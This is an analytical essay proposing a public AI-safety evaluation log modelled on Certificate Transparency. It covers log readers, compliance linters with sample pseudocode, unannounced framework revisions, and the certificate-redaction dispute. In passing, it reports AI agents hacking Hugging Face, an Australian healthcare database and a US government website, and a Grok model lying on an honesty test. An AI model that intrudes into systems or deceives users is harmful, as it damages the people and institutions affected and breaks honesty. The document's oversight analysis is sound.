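| Academics | Only what published rules require | Moderate | High | No |

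Knowledge is the scarcest of the four. A skilled and motivated reader can scrutinize a log's entries, but can't notice that one is missing without some independent reason to expect it.

### Evaluators and government testers

Outside evaluators are the readers most like domain owners. Suppose Alder pays a testing firm called Rowan to find out how readily Heron 1 deceives its users. Rowan knows when it ran the test, what the score was and which version Alder said it was testing. It has to find only one entry, which takes minutes, and it will see immediately if the score in the log is wrong.

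Rowan may not be free to complain, though, because its contract may give Alder a say over what it publishes, and it would like Alder to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. It would help a log considerably if contracts also let the evaluator state publicly that an entry is missing or wrong, without revealing anything else. Better still, the log could accept records directly from registered evaluators, so Alder couldn't leave out Rowan's test.

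Rowan still can't vouch for tests that Alder ran without it. If Rowan accessed Heron 1 over the internet, it also has to take Alder's word for which weights it tested.

Government testers have similar knowledge and aren't paid by the developer. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump asked developers that month to voluntarily submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", and told several agencies to develop a classified process for testing them. Officials would know which models they had received and how those models scored. Secrecy might stop them from publishing a score, but they could perhaps still confirm that the log has an entry for the test. Officials also have a reason to be tactful, because a developer that disliked the attention could stop submitting models.

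### Employees

Only people inside Alder would know about the nine extra runs. With a public log, the engineer who started them could check in a minute whether the company had disclosed them. She could also make a precise complaint, such as "The hacking test also ran on 12 and 13 March", which reveals nothing dangerous and which an investigator can check against the company's computing records. Without a log, she would have to make the much vaguer complaint that a system card gave a misleading impression.

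Whether an employee feels safe complaining depends partly on the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the whistleblower rules in California's AI law as a way to enforce its transparency duties. Large developers must let certain employees report concerns anonymously within the company. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, these concerns can involve a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The summary also mentions attorney's fees for a plaintiff who successfully sues over a breach of these protections.

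According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on any investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law overall but credits it with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

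It's less clear that a missing log entry would qualify. SB 53 doesn't require a log, and one unrecorded run may not amount to a catastrophic risk. But *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the act obliges large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Alder promised in its framework to log every run of a required test, leaving nine out would arguably break the law, and the promise would then protect the engineer who reported the violation.

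She would still need to be careful about whom she told. LawAI notes that California's general whistleblower law covers reports to a government agency or to someone with authority over the employee, and a journalist is neither. If a contractor ran the tests, its staff might have no protection under these rules. A federal bill would cover independent contractors and former employees, but it was still pending after Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Even if she complained anonymously, her manager could probably guess it was her if only five people knew about the extra runs.

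### Customers

A company that builds its product on Heron 1 wants to know whether the model answering its requests is one that Alder tested and approved. Customers who can download the weights can hash the file and look for the hash in the log. Those who can only send requests to the model over the internet need other evidence.

One possibility is hardware-signed attestation, in which a chip in the server signs a statement about what the server has loaded. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, suggests using it to show that a model's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, matches the published version. In principle the chip could also sign a hash of the weights, and the customer's software could look it up in the log on every connection. This would work like a browser's certificate check, and the customer would need no expertise. But the developer would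 have to install the system, and Chan notes that it might reduce performance somewhat.

Without attestation, customers can still watch for changes in a model's behaviour. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks over time what models refuse to write about. It covers more than 400 social issues and models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the paper reports that it can detect policy changes the companies didn't announce. A customer could rerun a fixed set of questions every week and look for a new deployment record whenever the answers shifted. The shift alone wouldn't show whether the developer had changed the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

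A deployment record would have helped Google's customers in February 2026. That month Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that the company had run more safety tests before the launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update.

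In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's account of the episode, Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That may be right, but customers couldn't check it. A record with a hash of the weights would have committed Google, on the day of the update, to one answer about which model Deep Think was using.

### Victims of an incident

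The victim of an attack by an AI agent may know that an incident record is due before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It had evidence on its own servers, a strong motive to search for a record and a narrow range of dates to check. It lacked only the developer's name, and a log covering all the large developers would have let it search their incident records together.

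Governments have been in this position too. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* reports that Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked the country's national healthcare database and that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell his government. The same week, the research lab Transluce said that apparent OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website, and OpenAI confirmed that its AI had meddled with the site. If OpenAI had been logging incidents, Australia could have checked whether the company recorded the intrusion long before it told anyone.

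### Rivals and insurers

Rival developers have the skill to read a log and often a commercial reason to do so. Once a model is on sale, they can rerun a logged test and check whether the published score is plausible, but they can't see runs that the competitor left out. A company that accuses a rival of sloppy records also invites scrutiny of its own, and other people would discount the accusation because it came from a competitor.

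An insurer that covered losses caused by a model would want to know how the model was tested. It could hire experts and refuse to quote a price until the developer explained a gap in the log. But Brundage and colleagues mention insurers' unresolved requests to exclude AI risks from cover, and want governments to either approve or reject them. An insurer that excludes these losses has little reason to read the log.

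### What watchdogs already find

Some outsiders already read AI companies' documents roughly as they might read a log. The Midas Project's website Watchtower records changes to the companies' safety policies, announced or not, and apparent violations of them. Much of the collecting can be automated, though people still have to decide which changes matter. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU*, a public collection of AI companies' terms and policies, has tracked documents since November 2025 and now checks 56, from 12 services, twice a day.

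Some of Watchtower's findings took little more than comparing two published numbers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

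A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was harder to judge. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026 and classified it as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project thought this classification should have triggered extra safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators whom Gallagher cites thought the wording was clear, but no independent body was responsible for settling the question before the release.

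In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons such as chemical and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. It then released a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

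OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it had complied. It had evaluated the models against its older Preparedness Framework, which it said remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objects that that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

Whatever the legal answer, the Midas Project didn't need an informant to find the gap. OpenAI had promised four ratings for every new model and had released three models, so anyone could work out that 12 ratings were missing. If a framework specifies the records that every release needs, an outsider can notice when one is missing, which is the best available substitute for a domain owner's private knowledge. This check wouldn't reveal Alder's nine extra runs or a prototype that never leaves the company.

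Developers could respond by promising less in their frameworks, which would leave fewer gaps for outsiders to find in their logs. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance might lead developers to make their stated rules vaguer or drop the difficult ones. Gallagher accuses Anthropic of something similar. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate framework for legal purposes, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy and lacking binding safeguards.

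Academics can read the same material more systematically. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks to measure how often changes go unannounced. Watchtower doesn't try to measure this.

### Who pays the readers

In a funding appeal apparently written in late 2024, The Midas Project said that it had started that summer with less than $25,000 and that its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only full-time employee. Most of its money came from individual donors, and its largest institutional grant was $31,000. Johnston had heard that some institutions found adversarial work like this project's hard to support because of the legal and reputational risk.

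They had a point about the legal risk. Landymore reports for the news site Futurism that OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston in 2025, and that Johnston says the company asked him to identify every former employee the group had spoken to. Encode, another advocacy group, received a nearly identical demand. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon of OpenAI said the Encode subpoena was partly meant to preserve evidence for the company's legal dispute with Musk, and that the aim was to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes an OpenAI lawyer who said the groups kept dodging questions about who funded them.

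It's reasonable to ask who funds a watchdog, but demanding the names of former employees could frighten off the people best placed to tell it about a run missing from the log.

Taking money from the industry creates a different problem, because a full-time reader of the log shouldn't depend on the goodwill of a company whose entries it reads. According to *Our Funding*, the research group Epoch AI gets most of its income from grants and donations, but also has funding or contracts from organisations that include large AI companies such as Google. It created a well-known mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI. Such arrangements can produce good research, but the log's readers need more independence. Every developer could instead pay a fixed fee into a fund that none of them controls, and the fund could hire the readers.

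### A log small enough to read

CT needs millions of domain owners to check its logs, partly because nobody could examine billions of certificates by hand. An AI safety log would be far smaller. Suppose a dozen developers made a total of 10,000 entries a year. At ten minutes per entry, reading them all would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Spending another four hours on every tenth entry would occupy two or three more people. At $200,000 per person, including overheads, a staff of four would cost $800,000 a year.

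People who read the whole log would also learn what is normal, so they might notice that a developer had spent only two days on a test that usually took it three weeks, or had started giving its models fewer attempts per task. Domain owners who look only at their own certificates don't learn what is normal across the log.

A developer could try to overwhelm these readers with data. Hicks points out that releasing information in bulk can obscure the important parts, and software can produce thousands of trivial test runs overnight. This is another reason to require full entries only for the tests that approvals rely on, and only totals for the rest. A single team of four would also be easy to sue, befriend or stop funding, so paying for two teams would be safer.

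### Public readers and expert auditors

Even a diligent public reader couldn't tell whether Heron 1 really solved 42 tasks or whether the test was any good, but an auditor might be able to. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to examine the inside of the model, the company's governance records and its allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whom Hicks cites, argued more generally that publication can supplement regulation but can't replace it.

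Chan warns that outsiders may lack the time or technical background to use AI companies' reports on whether models behave as intended. Even an expert may not know whether the difference between 95% and 98% compliance matters.

These are good reasons not to rely on public readers alone, but auditors would benefit from a log too. An auditor who asks Alder for "all relevant evaluations" will get whatever Alder considers relevant. With the log, she can ask for the full transcripts behind entry 5, check that they support the score, and look in Alder's computing records for tests that aren't in the log. Alder can't tailor its list of runs to her, because it published the list before she arrived.

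Public readers could also notice when an audit was out of date. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and that findings should lapse when their key assumptions no longer hold. If an auditor approved one version of Heron 1 in April and Alder deployed another in May, anyone could see from the log that the audit did not cover the deployed version.

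Outsiders can also criticise the rules themselves, which an auditor told to check compliance may have no mandate to do. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. If so, even the twice-yearly audits that a draft US bill would require would achieve little unless someone pointed out that the standard was too low.

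## Which rule violations software could find

A handful of people could read a whole AI safety log, but comparing dates and hashes by eye would waste much of their time, and software can do it instead. CAs and browser vendors already use linters, programs that automatically check certificates against written rules, and their experience gives a fair idea of what such programs find and miss.

### What linters found in certificates

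The rules come mainly from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser vendors, which publishes the Baseline Requirements for website certificates. Many of these rules are mechanical. For example, every certificate must use version 3 of the standard format, which a program can check from the certificate alone.

*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced ZLint, a linter with 220 tests based on the Baseline Requirements and RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates. The tests covered 95% of the certificate-related clauses in the Requirements and 90% of those in the standard. ZLint reports a broken "must" as an error and an ignored "should" as a warning. Each test includes the date its rule took effect, so ZLint doesn't apply newer rules to older certificates.

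They ran ZLint on about 240 million certificates that browsers trusted, and the share with errors turned out to have fallen steeply.

| Year | Certificates | With errors | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
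| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

Much of the improvement came from a few big CAs with nearly perfect records. Let's Encrypt had made errors in only 13 of its 37 million current certificates. But almost half of the organisations that issued certificates had made errors in at least 10% of them, and 18 had made errors in every one. Most of these were small issuers. Nestlé, for instance, had issued 968 certificates, all of which lacked the same policy statement.

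A CA can issue thousands of faulty certificates by repeating one mistake, so a high count of errors doesn't necessarily mean it is careless in general. GoDaddy had the most faulty certificates, 38,215, but 95% of them dated from a few months in 2012 and 2013 and lacked the same required field.

Error rates had some value as a warning sign. Among the 16 issuing organisations with more than 100,000 certificates, those with higher error rates were more likely to have lost browsers' trust (a correlation of 0.71, or 0.58 after grouping organisations by parent company), but there was no such correlation among all organisations. Kumar and colleagues recommended using the results to decide which CAs to examine more closely, not as grounds for browsers to act directly.

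ZLint can't determine whether a CA really checked that an applicant controlled a domain, because the certificate doesn't contain that information, so a forged certificate for a bank could pass all 220 tests.

Software can also report violations where there are none. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* originally listed D-Trust, a German CA, as having errors in 99.8% of its certificates. After D-Trust pointed out the problem, the paper's errata withdrew the claim and attributed it to a bug in the code that ZLint used to read certificates. Anyone who writes a linter for AI records should publish the code, so that a developer can check an accusation before it spreads.

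Linters were first used to check certificates after issuance, but CAs now have to run them before certificates are issued. In June 2024, 25 CAs and three browser vendors (Apple, Google and Mozilla) voted unanimously for the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-75* (2024), a rule on linting before issuance. Mozilla's *CA/Required or Recommended Practices* gives 15 March 2025 as the deadline for CAs to build this into their systems. The CA runs the linter on a certificate that is complete except for the signature, so it can fix mistakes before they count as misissuance.

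### Which AI rules a program can decide

Software can check whether a rule was broken if the log records the relevant facts as dates, numbers, hashes or names from a fixed list. It can detect an approval that predates the evaluation it relies on, released weights that differ from the tested ones, a missing test for a risk named in the framework, or a transparency report published after the release it was supposed to accompany.

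Real rules vary a lot in this respect. The table gives examples, mostly from the framework texts and legal duties that Zhu reproduces or describes. The Google clause comes from Gallagher.

| Rule | What a program could settle |
|---|---|
| Microsoft (February 2026): discuss how to improve the framework "at least every twelve months" | Whether the log has an entry for such a discussion in the past year |
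| EU code: send each framework update to the AI Office within five business days | Whether the developer met the deadline |
| SB 53: publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Whether the developer met the deadline, but not whether the change was material |
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced): reassess a model after an increase of "4x or more in Effective Compute" | Whether one number is at least four times another |
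| xAI (December 2025, since replaced): keep a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" | Whether the score is below 50% |
| Google: evaluate again after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Only whether a new evaluation exists |
| Meta (April 2026): release a high-risk model only if "sufficient mitigations are defined, implemented and validated" | Only whether the record lists mitigations and tests of them |
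| xAI (June 2026): determine whether each risk is "acceptable" | Only whether somebody signed a conclusion |

Software can sometimes check only part of a rule. A program can easily count SB 53's 30 days, but it can't decide whether a change is a "material modification", which Zhu points out the law doesn't define. A developer that considers a change immaterial will say that the 30 days never started.

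Some numbers also depend on judgement. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as extra computing power, so Anthropic had to estimate it. A program could have compared two estimates but couldn't have checked whether either was right. Anthropic now relies on a risk report every three to six months instead. Zhu classifies the change as a weakening, but outsiders can check the new rule more easily, because they can tell whether a report is late without seeing Anthropic's computers.

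### Three checks on Alder's log

A short program could run three checks on the eight entries in Alder's fictional log.

The first check looks for an approval that came before its evidence. An approval can't cite an entry that doesn't exist yet, but a company could approve a model on 10 March, test it on 16 March and then log both in the proper order. The check therefore uses the dates Alder gives for the events.

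```
for each approval A:
    for each record R that A cites:
        if A.date < R.date:
            report "approved before the evidence existed"
```

The second check compares the weights that Alder approved with the weights it released.

```
for each deployment D:
    A = the approval that D relies on
    if D.weights != A.weights:
        report "released weights are not the approved ones"
```

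The third check looks for required tests that have no result. Like ZLint, it applies the rules that were in force at the time.

```
for each approval A:
    F = the framework version in force on A.date
    for each test T that F requires:
        if there is no completed run of T
           on A.weights, dated A.date or earlier:
            report "required test missing: " + T
```

Run on Alder's log, the program would produce this:

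```
Check 1, entry 7: passed
Check 2, entry 8: released weights are not the approved ones
                  (approved 7c1e, released d09b)
Check 3, entry 7: required test missing: biology
```

The approval in entry 7 is dated 24 March, after the hacking test on 16 March and the threshold decision on 18 March, so it passes the first check. The deployment in entry 8 fails the second check because its hash doesn't match. Entry 7 fails the third check. Alder's framework requires a biology test before release, and Alder planned one in entry 4, due on 22 March, but never logged a result or a cancellation.

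Neither failure proves that Alder did anything dangerous. It may have converted Heron 1 to a more compact format before release, and it may have run the biology test and forgotten to log it. But Alder would have to explain both, and a journalist could ask about them without knowing any biology.

The program wouldn't detect unlogged runs of the hacking test, or false dates that were in the right order.

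A developer could run the same checks before approving a release, as CAs now do before signing. But the log shouldn't reject a record that fails them. A CA that finds an error can decline to issue the certificate, but if Alder has already released the wrong weights, rejecting entry 8 would only keep the evidence out of the log.

### Where a person has to judge

Much of the argument about AI evaluations is about elicitation, meaning how well the testers drew out what a model can do. A program can confirm that Alder gave Heron 1 the planned five attempts per task, but it can't determine whether five were enough.

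OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a 90% score on CVE-Bench, a hacking test that asks a model to find and exploit flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran only 34 of the test's 40 challenges because it had trouble getting the rest to work on its systems, and it didn't let the model see the applications' source code. A linter could flag the six missing challenges if OpenAI had promised in its plan to run all 40. An expert would have to decide whether the missing challenges mattered and whether a real attacker would have had the source code.

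Even a clear pass or fail may not settle what a test is meant to show. A program could have verified that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to cross the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. However, OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for its High cybersecurity category, because the tests lack features of real networks such as active defenders. As a precaution, it still treated the model as High.

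Software also can't judge whether safeguards are good enough. A log might record that a developer hired a team to attack its safeguards for two weeks and that the team failed. Whether the remaining risk is "sufficiently" low depends on how good the team was and how much harm a successful attacker could do. A program can only check that a named person answered that question and gave reasons.

### Changes that frameworks' authors didn't announce

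Readers can't reliably check compliance with a framework unless they know what it required at the time. Zhu's study suggests that these requirements are hard to keep track of.

Zhu broke the frameworks down into individual commitments, from things a developer "must" do to things it "may" do, and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. This produced 710 commitments to trace. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences, who was responsible for it, or what the developer would disclose. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would have learned of the change.

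Developers had published an account for eight of the 12 pairs, which contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 64% were unannounced on the strict measure, which includes changes the account mentioned too vaguely for a reader to know what had happened. On the lenient measure, which counts only changes the account left out entirely, 30% were unannounced.

In its 2026 revision, Microsoft changed how often it promised to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to every twelve. Its changelog described this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which tells a reader that the interval changed but not that it doubled. The strict measure therefore counts the change as unannounced, while the lenient one doesn't.

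Some omissions were more serious. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. The next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned the change. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company was loosening its promises, but it left out 27 of 86 material changes entirely.

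Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share drops to a little under half if the 173 new commitments are included. On the strict measure, developers failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures are 33% and 30%. Developers apparently mentioned both kinds of change about as often but were vaguer about the weakenings.

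Nine times, a developer replaced a framework file with a different one at the same web address or under the same version label. Most of these edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a different dash. Zhu considered the changes material in only one file. In March 2025, Meta reworded its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones, and changed the condition for withholding a model from release.

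### How far to trust the figures

The lenient figure is the least reliable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. The difference comes mostly from deciding when an announcement is too vague to count as one.

AI models did much of the coding. A version of Anthropic's Claude assisted with the first pass and then repeated the exercise three times, and two other Claude models checked a sample of 50 cases. Zhu, who had a hypothesis to test, wrote the rules and settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic is also one of the developers in the study, so a check by another company's model, or preferably by people, would be useful.

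On that sample, the two checking models' judgments about which changes were material matched Zhu's almost perfectly. Agreement was much lower on whether the developer had announced those changes, with scores of 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Both are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. But the models' strict rates for the sample, 52% and 55%, were close to Zhu's 58%. This suggests that an AI model may not be a reliable check on the vaguer rules in a linter, since agreement was lowest on the question that needed the most interpretation.

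The 64% also omits xAI's four revisions, which came with no explanation, and five Anthropic revisions for which the company published redlines (marked-up copies that show every edit), so it isn't an average for the whole industry. Zhu has no comparable figure for other industries and warns that an unannounced change isn't necessarily concealed.

### What a log would have exposed

A log would have revealed all nine replaced files. The framework record contains a hash of the text, so a program could download each published framework every day and compare its hash with the logged one. A mismatch would not distinguish a corrected surname from Meta's change of scope, so somebody would have to read the changes.

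If the log also kept the text of every version, readers could produce their own redlines. Zhu tried this approach on a small Anthropic revision. The company's redline marked all five material changes, while its two written summaries left two unannounced on the strict measure. But a redline also marks trivial edits, such as corrected commas, and doesn't label the edits that weaken a promise.

Structured fields would help software detect changes to safety commitments. If Microsoft had logged its review interval as six months and later as twelve, a program could have detected the change. It could also have detected that Anthropic removed its trigger based on a fourfold increase in compute, if Anthropic had logged that trigger. A person would still need to assess changes to phrases such as "appropriate safeguards".

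A log would also preserve old versions. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. The current version's changelog describes them, but readers can't check that description against the originals. If the log held only hashes, a reader would still need to find a copy, but could then prove that it was genuine.

Zhu wants the law to require developers to list every material change and its direction. SB 53 requires only a justification, which a developer can give in general terms without identifying what it changed.

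### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that high cyber risk called for those safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The two readings differ by one condition:

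```
The Midas Project:
    if cyber is High:
        require misalignment safeguards

OpenAI:
    if cyber is High and the model has long-range autonomy:
        require misalignment safeguards
```

No additional record could have settled this dispute, because both sides knew that OpenAI had rated the model High and released it. They disagreed about what the framework said. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the system card, published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought OpenAI should have either followed the framework or changed it before the release.

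Records would have mattered more for the next question, whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it didn't, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A log of the threshold decision could have shown which tests the experts relied on and when they reached their conclusion, but the tests would still have been indirect.

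A linter would have helped most before the release, because OpenAI would have had to decide whether the rule contained the second condition before writing it as code. To add that condition later, the company would have had to log a new framework version, and everyone could have seen whether it did so before or after approving the model.

At the time, only a court could have imposed an answer, if California's attorney general had brought a case. Nolan reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation of a developer's own framework. A program could have checked the Midas Project's September complaint about missing risk tiers by counting the tiers.

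### Would checkable rules crowd out important ones?

If outsiders can check only some rules, developers may concentrate on those. A company could produce flawless records of weak tests, and people who saw the passed checks might think the model was safe. Kumar and colleagues similarly worried that constant attention to linters would train CAs "to simply pass linters" and remove one of the few outward signs of how well a CA was run. They thought this unlikely because the rules kept changing and CAs were still making errors despite the available linters. CAs now have to lint before issuing certificates, so a certificate that passes is probably weaker evidence of how well a CA is run than it was in 2017.

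A fixed limit gives a developer a reason to stop improving a model once it scores just below the limit, and this may already have happened in AI. After xAI set its 50% limit on the MASK test, it released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score that Gallagher gives as 49%, though that might be a coincidence. The company's June 2026 framework no longer contains the limit.

Clear thresholds can also distort the judgements used to apply them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could have forced the company to slow down. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but a linter could not have checked this, because it would have processed only the declaration.

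These are reasons to be careful about what a passed check means, but they aren't good reasons to do without checks. Developers have been removing numbers from their frameworks even without a linter to avoid, and vague rules are at least as easy to satisfy on paper as precise ones. Google DeepMind used to illustrate one of its thresholds with AI progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and now refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Naver, a South Korean company, dropped a rule that called for a new assessment after a sixfold increase in performance.

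Legislators have to decide how much precision to demand. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength because the technology changes quickly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces. The state has to revisit the law every year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It could therefore start with a few dates, hashes and required tests and see how developers respond.

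The log's staff could also publish the results in a way that discourages box-ticking. Alder's page could show the two failed checks next to a list of questions that no program had answered, such as whether five attempts per task were enough. A computer would run the three checks in less than a second, so the readers could spend their working year on those questions.

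## Confidential entries and the dispute over redaction

Alder might agree to log every test of Heron 1 but refuse to publish all the details. Some businesses that buy web certificates had a similar objection to CT. A certificate names the sites it covers, and a log makes those names public, so a company that orders a certificate for merger-with-acme.example.com effectively discloses the merger.

In 2016 and 2017, CAs and browser makers argued about whether to allow redaction, which meant hiding part of a name in a log entry, and the CAs lost.

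### What website owners wanted to hide

A host name consists of labels separated by dots. In topsecret.example.com, the registered domain example.com is public anyway, but the owner may want to keep the label "topsecret" private. Kirk Hall of the CA Entrust argued for this in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* (2017), a post to an industry mailing list. He wrote that business customers wanted certificates for machines behind their firewalls without revealing the layout of their networks. He also wrote that makers of internet-connected devices, such as security cameras, wanted to hide where the devices were and how many they had shipped. *Name Redaction for Mass Devices* (2017), a draft by Tadahiko Ito of the CA Secom, warned that logs could help attackers hijack such devices in huge numbers.

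Chrome was going to distrust unlogged certificates, but companies already had ways to keep a name out of the logs. Entrust's *Certificate Transparency Deployment in 2017* (2016) found a drawback in each. A company could use a private CA, but then it had to install that CA's root certificate on every device that connected. It could also buy a wildcard certificate for \*.example.com, which works for topsecret.example.com without naming it, but administrators might then put the same key on hundreds of servers, and anyone who stole it could impersonate them all.

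### How soon strangers notice a logged name

In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018), Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues tested whether anyone was watching the logs for new targets. They created 11 subdomains with random 12-character names, obtained a certificate for each, and did not reveal the names anywhere else.

The first DNS lookup for each name came between 73 and 197 seconds after its certificate entered a log. Nine of the 11 names received their first web connections within about two hours, and the other two after more than a week. Some of the activity was probably harmless, since one of the networks belonged to a company that sells security data about domain names. But the researchers thought one machine was probably malicious. It was on a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, and it tried 30 ports, the numbered channels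 through which a computer accepts connections.

Researchers used the logs to guess names that weren't in them. By attaching common labels from logged certificates to other domains, they found 18.8 million working names, only 1.1 million of which were already in a large public database. The word lists that hackers normally use were poor in comparison. One popular tool came with 101,000 labels, only 16 of which appeared in logged certificates.

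An attacker who learns a server's name still has to find a way in, and the study doesn't report any break-ins. The logs were useful to defenders too. Scheitle and colleagues searched them for names imitating Apple, PayPal, Microsoft, Google and eBay, and found more than 126,000 that were probably meant for stealing passwords.

### The proposed remedies

*Certificate Transparency: Domain Label Redaction* (2017), a draft by Rob Stradling of Comodo (now Sectigo) and Eran Messeri of Google, describes three ways to hide a name. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

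Wildcard certificates were the simplest way to hide private domain names, but a wildcard hides only the leftmost label. It can't conceal both private labels in top.secret.example.com, and the industry's rules forbid wildcards in EV certificates.

A company with many private servers could instead have its own intermediate certificate, which can sign certificates only for names under example.com. The CA would log this name-constrained intermediate but none of the certificates signed with it. The public would learn that somebody could issue certificates for example.com, but not how many had been issued or for which servers.

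Label redaction would have covered every case, at the price of much more complicated software. The CA would replace the private label in the logged precertificate with a question mark and a hash:

```
topsecret.example.com  ->  ?[hash of key ID and "topsecret"].example.com
```

A browser that received the full certificate could hash the label and compare the result with the logged version. The domain owner could hash the labels it knew to recognise its own servers. But the key ID, which identifies the certificate's public key, was visible to everyone, so an attacker could hash a list of likely labels and look for a match. Stradling and Messeri therefore advised against redacting predictable labels such as "www". They also mentioned Ayer's suggestion to add a random value, called a salt, that would appear in the certificate but not in the log.

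Google had ordered Symantec to log its certificates from June 2016, and Symantec set up a separate log, Deneb, for redacted entries without waiting for a standard. In the discussion under Sleevi (2016), *Name Redaction*, Sanjay Modi of Symantec explained that customers could monitor their domains in Deneb and still keep names private. But Chrome didn't accept SCTs from Deneb, and anybody could copy an entry from Deneb into another log. Ayer pointed out that a redacted Symantec precertificate had already turned up in two logs that Chrome trusted.

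### Why the browser makers refused

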